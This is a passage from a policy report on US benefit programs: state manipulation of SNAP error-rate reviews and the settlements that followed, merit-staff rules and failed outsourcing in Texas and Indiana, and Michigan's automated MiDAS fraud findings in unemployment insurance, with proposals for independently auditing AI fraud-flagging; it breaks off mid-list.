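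The Service also paid yearly bonuses to the states with the lowest and the most improved error rates, until Congress ended the bonuses in the 2018 farm bill. Between 2004 and 2015 the Service awarded more than $220 million in bonuses and assessed almost $27 million in penalties, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor. For most states, then, the money at stake was a bonus they could win by outperforming other states.

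### What states changed

States could reduce errors by choosing options that gave households less to report. Under simplified reporting, a household reports fewer income changes between eligibility reviews, which leaves fewer chances for the household to miss a change or the caseworker to mishandle one. Another option let states drop the asset limit for many applicants, so caseworkers no longer had to verify their savings. Both changes lowered the error rate and spared families paperwork. But simplified reporting also changed what counted as an error, because a family whose income rose might keep a benefit that was now too high without anyone breaking a rule. The Service made a similar change in 2012 when it raised the error threshold from $25 to $50, which reduced the error rate without correcting any household's payment.

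These policies did not depend on keeping people out of SNAP. In fiscal 2013 the program had its highest participation, 47.6 million people a month, and its lowest reported error rate, 3.2 percent. That error rate later proved unreliable, which weakens this evidence.

States also expanded data matching, which compares what a household reports with other records. Matching can catch wages that a household forgot to report, but its effect on the error rate is hard to separate from that of other changes states were making. When the Service complained that the auditors had overlooked other reasons for falling rates, the auditors replied that they had found no evidence that data matching, training or better eligibility systems explained the sudden drops they were investigating.

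Arizona, California, New York and Texas went further and fingerprinted applicants, mainly to catch people enrolling twice under different names. California, New York and Texas stopped in 2011 and 2012. Fingerprints were poorly suited to reducing payment errors because they verify an applicant's identity but not wages or rent. They also gave eligible people another reason not to apply, and quality control could not detect this because people who never apply appear in neither sample.

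### How states gamed the measure

Doubts about the reviews are nearly as old as the penalties. In *Food Stamp Program* (1986), GAO found the reviews in three states generally adequate but said they could be improved, and noted that a federal regulation required states to drop some cases. A year later, a National Academy panel warned that state reviewers were being asked to serve a federal interest that could conflict with their own state's. It recommended that only the federal government review cases.

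In September 2015 the Office of Inspector General published an audit of eight states. Seven had hired private consultants to help with their error rates, as had some counties in the eighth, California. The consultants trained the reviewers who counted errors and paid little attention to the caseworkers who made them.

The auditors described several techniques for reducing the errors found. If a household's pay stubs showed an overpayment, the reviewer could ask for more stubs, hoping that a longer average would lower its calculated income. In one case this cut the error from $91 to $74. A reviewer could also help the household find expenses it had never reported, such as prescriptions, because deducting them raised the benefit it was due. In another case, a consultant suggested averaging child support over a longer period and asking about child care costs, and the error fell from $164 to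 $84.

Some of these corrections may have brought the figure closer to what the family was really due. But they were made only in cases where the reviewer had already found an error, which biased the error rate downward. If reviewers had examined the apparently correct cases as hard, they would have found errors in some of those too, and the two effects might have balanced.

One state's committee reviewed 53 error cases and reduced or removed the error in 16 of them, which lowered the state's error rate from 3.45 to 2.91 percent. In the seven states with consultants, the reported rate fell by an average of 55 percent between the year before the hire and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38 to 1.11 percent. Four of the seven soon received bonuses totaling over $15 million. One state's SNAP director told the auditors that the bias was "an inevitable consequence of States competing against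 each other for bonus money".

Federal reviewers should have caught this. They rechecked 20,022 cases in fiscal 2011 and disagreed with the state in 129, or about 0.6 percent. The auditors looked at 60 rechecked cases and judged that the reviewers had mishandled 27. States had sent partial files, and reviewers had largely accepted them. One reviewer told the auditors that he asked for more information only when he saw a blatant discrepancy. The Service's national office found in 2012 and 2013 that between 21 and 60 percent of the rechecks it sampled from each region were inadequate, and it responded with letters and telephone calls.

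### Two missing years and seven settlements

The Service had begun its own investigation in 2014, before the audit came out. According to USDA's memo on the findings, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*, it expected to assign rates to several states that had used biased methods, but the problem proved too widespread. According to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, the Service could not validate the data from 42 of 53 state agencies. It published rates for the other 11 and paid bonuses to ten of them. It announced no national rate for 2015 or 2016. The penalty formula starts from the national rate, so it could not produce a penalty for either year, even for the states that had spoiled the data.

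When USDA resumed publishing national rates, the rate for fiscal 2017 was 6.3 percent, up from 3.66 percent for 2014. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2018) attributes the new figure to better reporting. Part of the increase may have been a real decline in accuracy, because the rate kept rising, to 7.36 percent in 2019. But such a decline can't easily explain some states' changes, such as Florida's increase from 0.42 to 6.42 percent. South Dakota's rate barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.21 percent, so a very low rate alone did not prove manipulation.

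The Justice Department then pursued states under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained with false information. Its cases centered on one consultant, Julie Osnes of Pierre, South Dakota. In the Justice Department's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, Virginia admits that her firm trained reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct, and to drop the case from the sample if they could not. Reviewers told their supervisors that the methods lacked integrity, but their manager pressured and intimidated them into using the methods anyway. Staff said this included threats of dismissal and the loss of teleworking. Wisconsin's admissions, in the Justice Department's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*, include discouraging households from cooperating so that reviewers could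 drop their cases, and leaving verifying information out of the files it sent to Washington.

Alaska paid $2.49 million, according to Legal Newsline's *Justice Department secures $2.5 million from Alaska's Health and Social Services*, and Louisiana paid over $3.9 million, according to the Justice Department. The Northside Sun reported that Mississippi paid $5 million and had already paid Osnes $463,000 for her services between 2011 and 2017. Osnes and her firm paid $751,571, according to the Justice Department's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2020) put the total at $41 million by June 2020, which leaves about $15 million for Texas, the remaining state.

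| State | Settlement | Error rate, 2014 | Error rate, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | about $15 million | 0.63% | 4.13% |
| Virginia | $7.15 million | 4.73% | 9.70% |
| Wisconsin | $6.99 million | 2.55% | 7.17% |
| Mississippi | $5 million | 1.16% | 3.29% |
| Louisiana | over $3.9 million | 1.55% | 6.56% |
| Alaska | $2.49 million | 0.89% | 7.27% |

The government recovered more from these cases than it had assessed in error penalties over the previous decade. But the settlements came years after the conduct and required an audit, a criminal-style investigation and complaints from state employees.

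### What the agency and the states replied

The Service said it already had guidance against biased reviews and agreed to reissue and strengthen it. It objected that the auditors had drawn conclusions from 140 cases. The auditors replied that they had chosen the cases at random and looked further where necessary. The Service also defended parts of its handbook. The auditors wanted reviewers to count errors in a way that would have raised many states' error rates, and the Service answered that this would penalize states for benefits that were correct under the statute. On federal-only reviews, it cited a 1989 study that found little evidence they would give different results and estimated they would cost the federal government 16 percent more. The auditors pointed out that the study predated the consultants. The Service agreed to look at the idea again.

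States also object to what the error rate measures. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* notes that a state can be charged with an error even when the caseworker decided correctly, if the household's circumstances change before the sampled month. The American Public Human Services Association, which represents state agencies, stresses in *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) that most errors are unintentional and that the rate does not measure fraud. Both points are fair but do not excuse the biased reviews, although state officials who think the measure is unfair may feel less guilty about gaming it.

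Congress responded in the 2018 farm bill by directing the department to oversee states' contracts with consultants, to bar anyone who knowingly submits false quality control data, and to examine the integrity of at least two states' reviews each year where practicable. At that minimum pace, examining all 53 agencies would take more than 26 years. When Delaware failed to meet the sampling and completion requirements for fiscal 2023, the Service assigned it an error rate of 22.8 percent instead of the 13.88 percent the state had reported.

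### An AI rule that rests on a self-reported number

SNAP reviewers took a second look only at cases that seemed to contain errors, dropped the cases of people who did not answer letters, and sent Washington a summary in place of the full record. They did this in a system with a 400-page handbook and federal rechecks. The same could happen if a federal agency allowed a state to flag suspected fraud with AI only if fewer than 5 percent of the flags proved wrong. State employees would decide which flags were wrong, and the state would report the figure, probably with less guidance and federal checking at the start than SNAP had.

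The SNAP record suggests some protections. Federal staff or an outside auditor should draw the sample and take complete records directly from the state's system. The SNAP statute already lets the Secretary demand access to "the entire information systems" that hold the records. The measure should count people whom the software wrongly turned away, and any penalty should allow for the margin of error. States should not receive bonuses for the best scores if they measure their own performance.

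Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that SNAP's reviews cost about $100 million a year, partly because each case takes around nine hours. An auditor can test software more directly than a caseworker. If a state preserves the version it used, the auditor can run invented cases through it, change one fact at a time and compare the results, without relying on the state's account of how the software performed.

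## Staffing rules, outsourcing and federal warnings, 2005 to 2026

Quality control checks SNAP decisions after states make them, while a separate federal condition, the merit-staff rule, controls who may make them. The rule was written in the 1970s to regulate hiring, but it has become the main federal limit on how much of SNAP a state can automate.

### What the merit-staff rule requires

Under a merit system, an agency hires and promotes people for their qualifications, not their political connections. The Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use merit-system employees for certification, which means deciding whether a household qualifies for SNAP and for how much. *Program administration and personnel requirements*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that dates from 1978, bars volunteers and other outsiders from interviewing or certifying applicants, with exceptions for disaster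 victims, rural Alaska and some households that receive federal disability or old-age payments. Outsiders may help people apply and gather their documents, and they may also run fraud detection. A state can therefore use a contractor's fraud model without breaking the rule, unless someone who is not a state employee uses the results to change a household's benefits.

In USDA's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), the Food and Nutrition Service sorted the work into three groups:

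| Who may do the work | Examples |
|---|---|
| Merit staff only | Interviews, eligibility decisions, appeals, complaints about a particular case, acting on reported changes |
| Contractors, with federal approval | Screening, help with applications, scheduling interviews, pursuing missing documents, taking down reported changes |
| Contractors, after notice to the Service | Scanning, data entry that cannot affect eligibility, data matching without contact with the household, telling callers the status of their case |

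A state must give at least 120 days' notice of a major change, which can include cutting merit staff by 5 percent in one year or 8 percent over two years. If a state hires contractors for the middle group without approval, the Service can refuse to pay the federal share of the cost.

The staffing rule came to cover software because federal officials defined automation by the employees it replaces. In the 2008 farm bill, Congress told the Secretary of Agriculture to review major changes in state operations, including much heavier reliance on automated systems for work that merit staff used to do. In USDA's *Federal Support for Enrollment and Application Processing Costs* (2010), the Service wrote that states could buy data matching from private brokers without approval, but that deciding whether the data were good enough to verify a household's claim was a key part of certification. By that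 reasoning, software that accepts or rejects a pay stub does certification work. Federal guidance of January 2024 went further and required a waiver or demonstration project for any use of AI, according to APHSA's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024).

The rule is poorly suited to this purpose, because a caseworker who accepts every machine recommendation without reading the file still satisfies it, as long as the state hired them properly. Texas and Indiana had already shown that a final signature does little to protect people if the work before it goes wrong.

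### Texas

In 2003 the Texas legislature approved a plan to replace dozens of local benefit offices and thousands of state workers with four privately run call centers, which supporters expected to save more than $600 million over five years. The consulting firm Accenture won an $899 million contract in June 2005. Its workers would take applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance by phone, fax, mail and internet, check the information and pass the cases to state employees, who would decide them.

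The Food and Nutrition Service objected from the start, according to thousands of pages of state documents that Dave Mann of the Texas Observer describes in *What Hawkins Knew*. Mann reports that the state asked for bids in July 2004 without federal approval, and that four days later the Service wrote that Texas was proceeding at its "own risk". The Service asked for 60 days to review the contract, but the state sent it on June 28, 2005, and signed it the next day. Federal officials approved the contract that November but paid for only the first three months, and said the schedule seemed unrealistic. Texas lost about $12 million in federal money for the months before approval.

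That was roughly 2 percent of the savings the state expected. Albert Hawkins, who ran the state's health and human services agency, told legislators that he didn't think the contract needed prior approval and that he had followed the legislature's direction.

The call centers opened for two counties around Austin on January 20, 2006. Accenture's subcontractor used software that could not exchange data with TIERS, the state's new eligibility system, so workers typed the same information into both. To meet the opening date, the state and Accenture had agreed to a reduced readiness test that left out staffing levels, training, call routing and whether the two systems worked together. A state spokeswoman told Mann that the agency had tested the missing elements itself.

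Callers waited on hold while applications piled up. One batch of renewal letters, dated May 8, gave April 15 as the deadline, and applications faxed to one number went to Seattle. The contract also paid Accenture as much for an application that expired because documents were missing as for a complete one, so the company had little reason to chase the documents. The Texas Health and Human Services Commission's own review, *Transforming Eligibility Services* (2007), found that workers had asked families for information the families had already sent, because nobody had attached it to the right file.

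Texas stopped the rollout on May 10, 2006. Children's Medicaid enrollment, which had been growing for years, fell by 118,000 in nine months. Enrollment in the separate Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) also fell, by as many as 27,000, but it had already been shrinking and Texas was changing the program's rules at the same time. More than 800 experienced state workers had moved to other state jobs after hearing that theirs would be eliminated, and hundreds more had quit. The state's food stamp error rate rose above the national average in 2006 for the first time in years.

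The state first cut the contract to $541 million, then decided in March 2007 to end it. Hawkins blamed long disagreements over money and the company's changing role, according to the news report *Texas terminating deal with main social services contractor*. Problems continued in TIERS, which Deloitte had built. The Texas State Auditor's Office found that 48.71 percent of the year's food stamp applications in the system were still pending in September 2007.

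### Indiana

Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM in December 2006, while the Texas project was failing. Governor Mitch Daniels called the state's existing system the worst in the country. Under the new one, applicants would use a website and call centers instead of visiting a caseworker in a county office. The State of Indiana (2006) announced that the contract reserved every final eligibility decision for state employees.

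Federal officials were more involved this time. They reviewed the contract for 60 days before the state signed it, and the Agriculture Department approved the funding, according to the Indiana governor's office (2006). In March 2007 the Service's regional administrator, Ollice Holden, required a plan for what the state would do if it had too few merit staff, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Outsourcing plan for Indiana's welfare system begins with state workers' switch* (2007). But reviewers had little evidence for judging the design. GAO reported in 2007 that information on the results of food stamp call centers and online services was limited.

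Indiana officials thought they had learned from Texas, whose call centers had used inexperienced workers. About 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees moved to the contractors. They averaged more than ten years of experience, and their pay and benefits were guaranteed for two years. A state official told Government Technology that the system eliminated individually assigned caseworkers so that anyone who answered the phone could help.

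The system opened in twelve counties in October 2007 and had problems immediately. Holden wrote to the state in 2008 that applications were taking longer in the pilot counties than before the change. The state nevertheless extended the system to 59 of its 92 counties. The state's later lawsuit alleged that workers lost documents and routinely denied applications to reduce the backlog.

An 80-year-old woman lost a $97 monthly Medicaid payment because she missed a scheduled call while she was in the hospital with heart failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011). The newspaper also reported that the state's negative error rate, the share of food stamp cases that it wrongly closed or denied, was below the national average from 2001 to 2007. In fiscal 2008 the rate more than doubled, to just over 13 percent, the largest increase in the country.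 That December, Daniels said the new system was "far better" than the old one.

The dates suggest that federal pressure came too late to be the main reason the contract ended. A new agency head, Anne Murphy, sent IBM a list of 36 problems in March 2009 and agreed on a correction plan with the company in July. Shortly afterward, CMS wrote that the state was breaking Medicaid rules and asked it for a separate correction plan. Murphy announced the termination in October. Holden had meanwhile told the state to consult the Service before expanding the system further, but in the same letter he confirmed $41.5 million for the year, the usual federal half of food stamp administrative costs, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal.

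IBM blamed its failures on the recession, floods and a surge of applications. The Indiana Supreme Court held in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) that IBM could not rely on those excuses because it had never used the contract's procedures for raising them, and that its failures amounted to a material breach. The trial court set the state's damages at $128 million, less $49.5 million that the state owed IBM. The award became final only in 2019, ten years after the termination, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Int'l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State* (2019).

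Indiana kept part of the system outsourced, giving IBM's largest subcontractor, Affiliated Computer Services, a new contract worth $638 million, but it returned decisions to local offices and increased face-to-face contact. The negative error rate fell to 4 percent in fiscal 2010, compared with 8.4 percent nationally, though the statewide figure includes the third of counties that had never left the old system. Daniels credited the state's freedom to change firms, while advocates for beneficiaries credited the return of caseworkers. The same subcontractor stayed, and many of its workers had once been state employees, so the advocates have the better explanation for the original failure, which is that nobody was responsible for a household's case from beginning to end.

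### How the Service tightened the rule

In November 2009 the department's under secretary, Kevin Concannon, wrote to every state that handing key processing duties to for-profit companies was "an unwise use of state and federal resources", according to *USDA*, an Associated Press report in The Oracle. A January 2010 memo made the Service's prior approval a condition of federal funding when states used anyone but merit staff for tasks involving contact with applicants, even if a state employee made the decision. If a state signed a $5 million contract for such work without approval, the Service could refuse to pay its usual $2.5 million share.

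Federal reviewers visiting the outsourced offices had found that contractors and state workers asked households the same questions and that files went missing between offices. The Service concluded that the model had "inherent flaws" because applicants had to go through a contractor to reach the employee who could decide their case.

The memo was a program letter, and later letters loosened its requirements. In 2010 the Service listed telling callers the status of a case as a task that needed approval. By 2024 it required only notice before a contractor could do this. Congress did not change the staffing requirement during that time.

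### The warning sequence

When a state runs SNAP badly, whatever the cause, the Service can act against its administrative money under section 276.4 of its regulations. Households' benefits continue. The steps, most of which PolicyRisk summarizes, are:

1. The Service notifies the state in writing and gives it a chance to correct the problem.
2. If the problem continues, the Service sends a formal warning, and the state has 30 days to show that it is correcting the failure.
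3. The Service can then suspend some or all of its payments for administration until the state complies, or permanently disallow them.
4. The state can appeal within the Department of Agriculture and then go to court.

A state can also claim good cause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good cause* lists grounds that include natural disasters, strikes by state staff, and changes in federal or state programs that seriously disrupt the state's management. A state that fell behind while carrying out the 2025 budget law might well cite such program changes.

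### North Carolina, Georgia and Rhode Island

In 2013 North Carolina introduced NC FAST, a single computer system for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. A fault slowed processing that summer, and federal officials estimated the backlog at 70,000 cases, according to WRAL's *As federal deadline arrives, NC food stamp updates go dark*. The backlog had fallen to about 26,000 by mid-November. On December 11 the Service warned that it could withdraw administrative funding, and complained that the state had not answered its questions or taken the steps it had laid out.

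The backlog then grew. By the end of December, more than 30,000 families had waited over a month, 9,200 of them for three months or longer, according to WRAL's *Despite USDA threat, NC food stamps backlog got worse* (2014). On January 23, 2014, the Service sent a second letter setting specific targets. According to WFAE (2014), the state had until February 10 to clear nearly 9,000 overdue emergency applications, which the law requires it to process within seven days, along with more than 5,000 regular applications and about 400 renewals that had waited over three months. If it failed, a formal warning would follow, and $88 million a year in federal administrative money would be at risk.

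The Associated Press (2014) reported that state and county workers had cut the list to 25 cases by the deadline. They cleared most of the rest by a second deadline of March 31. In April the Service said it was satisfied, so it never sent the formal warning.

The threat evidently had some effect, but the timing makes it hard to say how much. The state's count of pending applications and renewals fell from 32,997 on January 14 to 23,415 on January 23, the day of the second letter, according to Eastern North Carolina Now's *Urgent Update from DHHS*. So the work had sped up before the state had a deadline. By then the December letter was public and reporters were publishing the backlog figures. The agency objected that taking the money would make it harder for counties to help families.

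Counties achieved the improvement by hiring more people and paying overtime, according to WRAL. In May 2015 the Service warned North Carolina again, this time about slow processing generally, and asked for an improvement plan within 30 days. WFAE's *Federal Government Warns NC Again About Food Stamp Delays* (2015) reported that the backlogs had gone but applications still took too long. The deadline for clearing old cases had done little to speed up ordinary processing. The state disputed the federal figures.

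Georgia faced a similar threat to its administrative funding in 2014, after callers could not get through to its call center and renewals piled up. In Rhode Island, the courts had more effect than federal warning letters. The state launched a combined eligibility system built by Deloitte in September 2016, despite warnings from federal food stamp officials that it was not ready. Applicants who had waited too long for benefits sued that December. The state settled and promised to meet the legal deadlines. When it kept missing them, a federal judge appointed a special master, an outside expert who answers to the court, to oversee the repairs. A special master can stay until the system works, while the Service's letters to North Carolina set targets for two dates.

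Texas's $12 million is the only clear loss of federal administrative money among these five states, and it did not come from the warning sequence. The state had spent money before it had approval, so the Service could refuse to pay without proving that the program was badly run. Indiana said in its suit that it expected a federal fine of $1 million to $2 million, but that was for errors in calculating benefits. Withholding money for lack of prior approval is therefore a more credible threat than the warning sequence, although it works only if the state needs the money more than it wants the project.

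### Loosening the rule in 2026

In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the federal standards for merit systems, advised states that they could choose their own staffing methods unless another law required a particular one. On May 14, 2026, the Service told states in USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) that it was reviewing what this advice meant for SNAP, and encouraged them in the meantime to request demonstration projects in which contractors would do certification work. In 2010 the Service had written that the case for such a project would be "difficult to make".

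The SNAP regulation requires states to follow current merit standards "or any standards later prescribed" by the federal personnel agency, so that agency can change what a merit system means without a vote in Congress. But another sentence of the regulation reserves interviews for state agency employees, which excludes contractors' workers regardless of the personnel standards. This is probably why the Service is offering demonstration projects, for which it can waive its rules, and hasn't announced a general permission.

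Vacancies are the first practical reason to loosen the staffing rules. North Carolina's health department acknowledged continuing "workforce struggles" in county offices in NCDHHS's *Merit Based Requirements for Eligibility Determination Functions for FNS SNAP* (2025), a letter explaining the changed federal guidance. Contractors can add staff faster than a civil-service agency can, and a family that has waited two months for food gains nothing from a rule reserving its unopened file for a civil servant. States have also paid three quarters of administrative costs since October 2026, so they have more reason to look for cheaper ways to do the work. Indiana's results after 2009 offer some support for using contractors, since wrongful denials fell while a private firm handled much of the processing.

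Opponents want to keep the rule, as FRAC's *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity* argues. Their strongest evidence comes from Texas and Indiana, but both projects also changed the software, closed or bypassed local offices and rushed the schedule, so the failures cannot all be blamed on the use of contract staff. A better argument is that outsourcing makes a failed project harder to recover from. Texas had to rehire workers it had driven away, and Indiana spent a decade in court with a company it could not direct as it could its own staff.

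AI makes the choice matter more. The Service judges a tool partly by whether it takes over work reserved for merit staff, as USDA (2025) did with bots. If a demonstration project lets a contractor do that work, the contractor could also supply the model that recommends the decision, and a household could lose its benefits without any state employee seeing the case. The 2008 requirement to review major automation would still apply, but the Service would lose its simplest test for what a machine may not do.

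A demonstration project is supposed to test something, but the 2026 memo mentions customer service without setting any measure of success. In Indiana, 59 counties changed systems while 33 kept the old one, which allowed a comparison. A state that wants to try contractors could set up the same comparison deliberately by changing some counties first and publishing wrongful denials and processing times for both groups before expanding.

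## Fraud detection in unemployment insurance, 2011 to 2026

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment insurance fraud, set their penalties and begin collecting the money with no human review. During those years the U.S. Department of Labor was pressing every state to reduce wrong payments.

### How the department measures wrong payments

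The department's figures come from Benefit Accuracy Measurement, a continuous review that works much like SNAP quality control:

1. Each week the state draws a random sample of the payments it made that week. Over a year this comes to at least 360 payments in the ten states with the smallest workloads and 480 in the others, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*.
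2. Investigators in the state agency reconstruct the claim. They check the person's past wages and the reason the job ended, and whether the person was available for work, looked for a job or earned anything in the sampled week.
3. They calculate what the state should have paid. If the amount was wrong, they record the cause, who was responsible and whether it was fraud.
4. The department combines the states' results into a payment error rate, which it calls the improper payment rate.

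For a state that samples 480 payments and has an error rate near 10 percent, the simple formula from the SNAP example gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. If a state's measured rate is 9 or 11 percent, one year's sample therefore can't show whether its true rate is above or below a 10 percent limit.

Since 2001 states have also had to sample people they turned down, as the National Employment Law Project's *Workers Denied* (2025) describes. Each state reviews 450 denials a year, divided equally among people with too little past income, people who left a job for a disqualifying reason, and people who broke another rule, such as the duty to look for work. The payment error rate comes only from the sample of payments, so wrongly denying an eligible worker does not raise a state's rate the way paying an ineligible one does. In the 2024 reviews, investigators had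 no interview with the claimant in 19 percent of paid cases and in 41 to 56 percent of denials, depending on the type of denial.

### The campaign of 2011

Under a 2010 law, a federal program with a payment error rate above 10 percent is out of compliance, which brings extra scrutiny from Congress, the White House budget office and its department's inspector general. The reported rate for unemployment insurance that year was 11.2 percent, or more than $17 billion. In June 2011, the U.S. Department of Labor issued *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 19-11*, which told states to make the problem a top priority.

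The largest cause, at 29.3 percent, was people who went back to work and kept claiming benefits without fully reporting their wages. The department therefore required every state to start checking its claimants against the National Directory of New Hires by December 2011. Employers report new employees to this federal database, which Congress created to enforce child support. The department based the requirement partly on the "when due" clause, the federal provision that also requires states to pay eligible workers in full and on time.

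According to an attachment on how to run the match, the state should write to the claimant and the employer by the next business day, preferably by an automated process. As a safeguard, the state could not decide that there had been an overpayment until one of them verified the data. If neither answered, it could still deny benefits for failure to respond.

The U.S. Department of Labor offered states money through *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 26-11*. To get any of it, a state had to commit to seven activities, including the new-hire match, an online system for exchanging information with employers, and a strategy for reducing the longest-running overpayments by 30 percent in one year and 50 percent in two. The individual caps totaled at most $2.7 million for a large state, not counting money for groups of states building systems together. The grants could pay for automation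 and for joining the Treasury Offset Program, which collects debts from people's federal tax refunds. A state that broke its commitments would have to repay the money.

In September, the U.S. Department of Labor announced in *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 33-11* (2011) that it had picked six "high priority" states with the highest overpayment rates, but it did not name them. It used a three-year average, which reduces the sampling margin to about 1.5 percentage points. Federal experts would work on site in each state, and a state that made too little progress would face an intensive audit.

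In October 2011, Congress required states, as a condition of their administrative grants, to charge anyone who commits fraud a penalty of at least 15 percent on top of the overpayment. The requirement applies to cases established after October 21, 2013. The state must deposit that 15 percent in its unemployment fund. It can charge more and decide how to spend the amount above 15 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 02-12* (2011).

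The National Employment Law Project's *Protecting Workers Caught in the Rush to Recoup* (2015) argued that none of the federal plans emphasized protections for people a state wrongly accused. This criticism is mostly fair. The matching procedures included a safeguard, but the targets, deadlines and grants all concerned overpayments, and the June and September letters set no limit on wrongful denials.

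The campaign also missed its own target. The national improper payment rate fell from 12.0 percent in 2011 to 9.32 percent in 2013, but stayed above 10 percent every year from then through 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information*. In 2025 it was 13.14 percent, and the goal for 2026 is 9.9 percent. Better fraud software can do little about non-fraud errors, which the department says make up most wrong payments, or about strict or complicated eligibility rules, which it says tend to accompany higher rates.

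### How MiDAS worked

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing new software with private contractors in 2011. It wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later lawsuit. Two of the contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, played key roles, as the opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* records. The $47 million result was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It handled fraud cases in these steps:

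1. The software compared claimants' records with information from employers and other agencies. If it found a discrepancy, it flagged the claim.
2. If it had only an employer's total for a calendar quarter, it spread that income evenly across the weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called this "income-spreading".
3. It sent the claimant an online multiple-choice questionnaire, which did not explain the facts behind the flag, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).
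4. It put the answers through a logic tree, a fixed series of if-then rules. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to return the questionnaire.
5. It ended the person's benefits, added a penalty of four times the overpayment, and began collection, which could mean garnishing wages or intercepting tax refunds.

Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed $300 a week for the remaining eight weeks, truthfully reporting no wages for those weeks. Her employer reported $6,500 for the quarter, and the software spread that evenly over 13 weeks, assigning her $500 in wages for each. If $500 was enough to rule out any benefit, she appeared to have taken $2,400 by fraud. She would owe that sum plus a $9,600 penalty, compared with a federal minimum penalty of $360.

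A claimant could explain herself only if she saw the questionnaire, and the plaintiffs in the lawsuit said they often did not receive proper notice. The questionnaire might arrive long after she had found work and stopped checking her online account. Even if she saw it, she could not easily rebut the accusation because the agency had not disclosed its basis.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS also often accused people of fraud without all the relevant information. State records that the Detroit Free Press obtained pointed to a major fault in importing data as the cause.

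### The reviews and the lawsuits

The agency stopped making computer-only fraud findings in August 2015. Late the next year, it worked with the Labor Department to re-examine a first group of 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged as fraud. Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, said running a fully automated system had violated federal law and called for a review of every case.

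The state finished that wider review in August 2017. The alleged fraud cases involved 49,910 people, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency. Nearly 5,000 cases had already gone through appeals. Reviewers examined the other 62,784 and reversed about 44,000, or 70 percent. The state announced $20.8 million in refunds, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

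A computer alone had decided 40,195 of those cases, and reviewers reversed 85 percent of them. The computer had started the other 22,589 and referred them to employees, and the totals imply that reviewers reversed more than 40 percent of these. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) had earlier reported a similar rate, 47.5 percent, among cases with some staff involvement, and traced 72 percent of those reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages. Employees who worked from the software's weekly figures accepted many of its mistakes. Human review perhaps halved the error rate, but it remained far too high for an accusation of fraud.

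Michigan law set the penalty, and Wanda Stokes, head of the Talent Investment Agency, said she could not lower it on her own, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. She planned to ask legislators for a more reasonable penalty.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that the agency agreed early in 2017, in a federal suit, to make its post-2015 practices binding. The agreement secured the new procedure for future claimants, but people seeking compensation for the old one had a harder time. Patti Jo Cahoo and four others sued agency officials and the contractors, describing seized refunds and lost benefits and alleging consequences that included eviction and bankruptcy. By the Sixth Circuit's account, it let one claim proceed in 2019, that officials had deprived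 the plaintiffs of property without due process, and the case was before it again in 2023. In a separate state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, seven years after it stopped the computer-determined fraud findings.

### How far Washington drove the design

The timing suggests that federal pressure may have led to MiDAS. Michigan began the project in the year of the federal campaign, and automatic fraud findings started in October 2013, the month the federal penalty took effect. The grants paid for automated matching and links to the Treasury's refund program, both of which the Michigan system had. The penalty law also let a state keep most of a large penalty outside its unemployment fund. In the example above, federal law would have required Michigan to deposit only $360 of the $9,600 in the fund.

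The direct evidence is thin, though, and much of it suggests that Michigan, rather than the federal government, was responsible. Federal matching procedures required verification by the claimant or the employer, but MiDAS treated a failure to respond as fraud. The U.S. Department of Labor recommended that states make flagged claimants speak to an employee before claiming again. The most a large state could receive from the individual grants was less than 6 percent of the cost of MiDAS. Michigan chose the penalty that ruined people, which was more than 25 times the federal minimum, and according to court records, the state agency wanted to automate. No public document shows that federal officials asked Michigan to find fraud automatically, or that Michigan was one of the six high-priority states.

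Federal pressure probably helped cause the matching, and the federal government rewarded states for finding overpayments without checking how many of the findings were wrong. Michigan and its contractors decided what the computer would do with a match.

### Program Letter 01-16

On October 1, 2015, two months after Michigan had stopped, the department sent every state the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015). It presented the contents as a reminder of duties that states had already accepted with their administrative grants. The legal basis was the "when due" clause, together with another clause that guarantees a fair hearing to people whose claims a state denies. The main requirements are:

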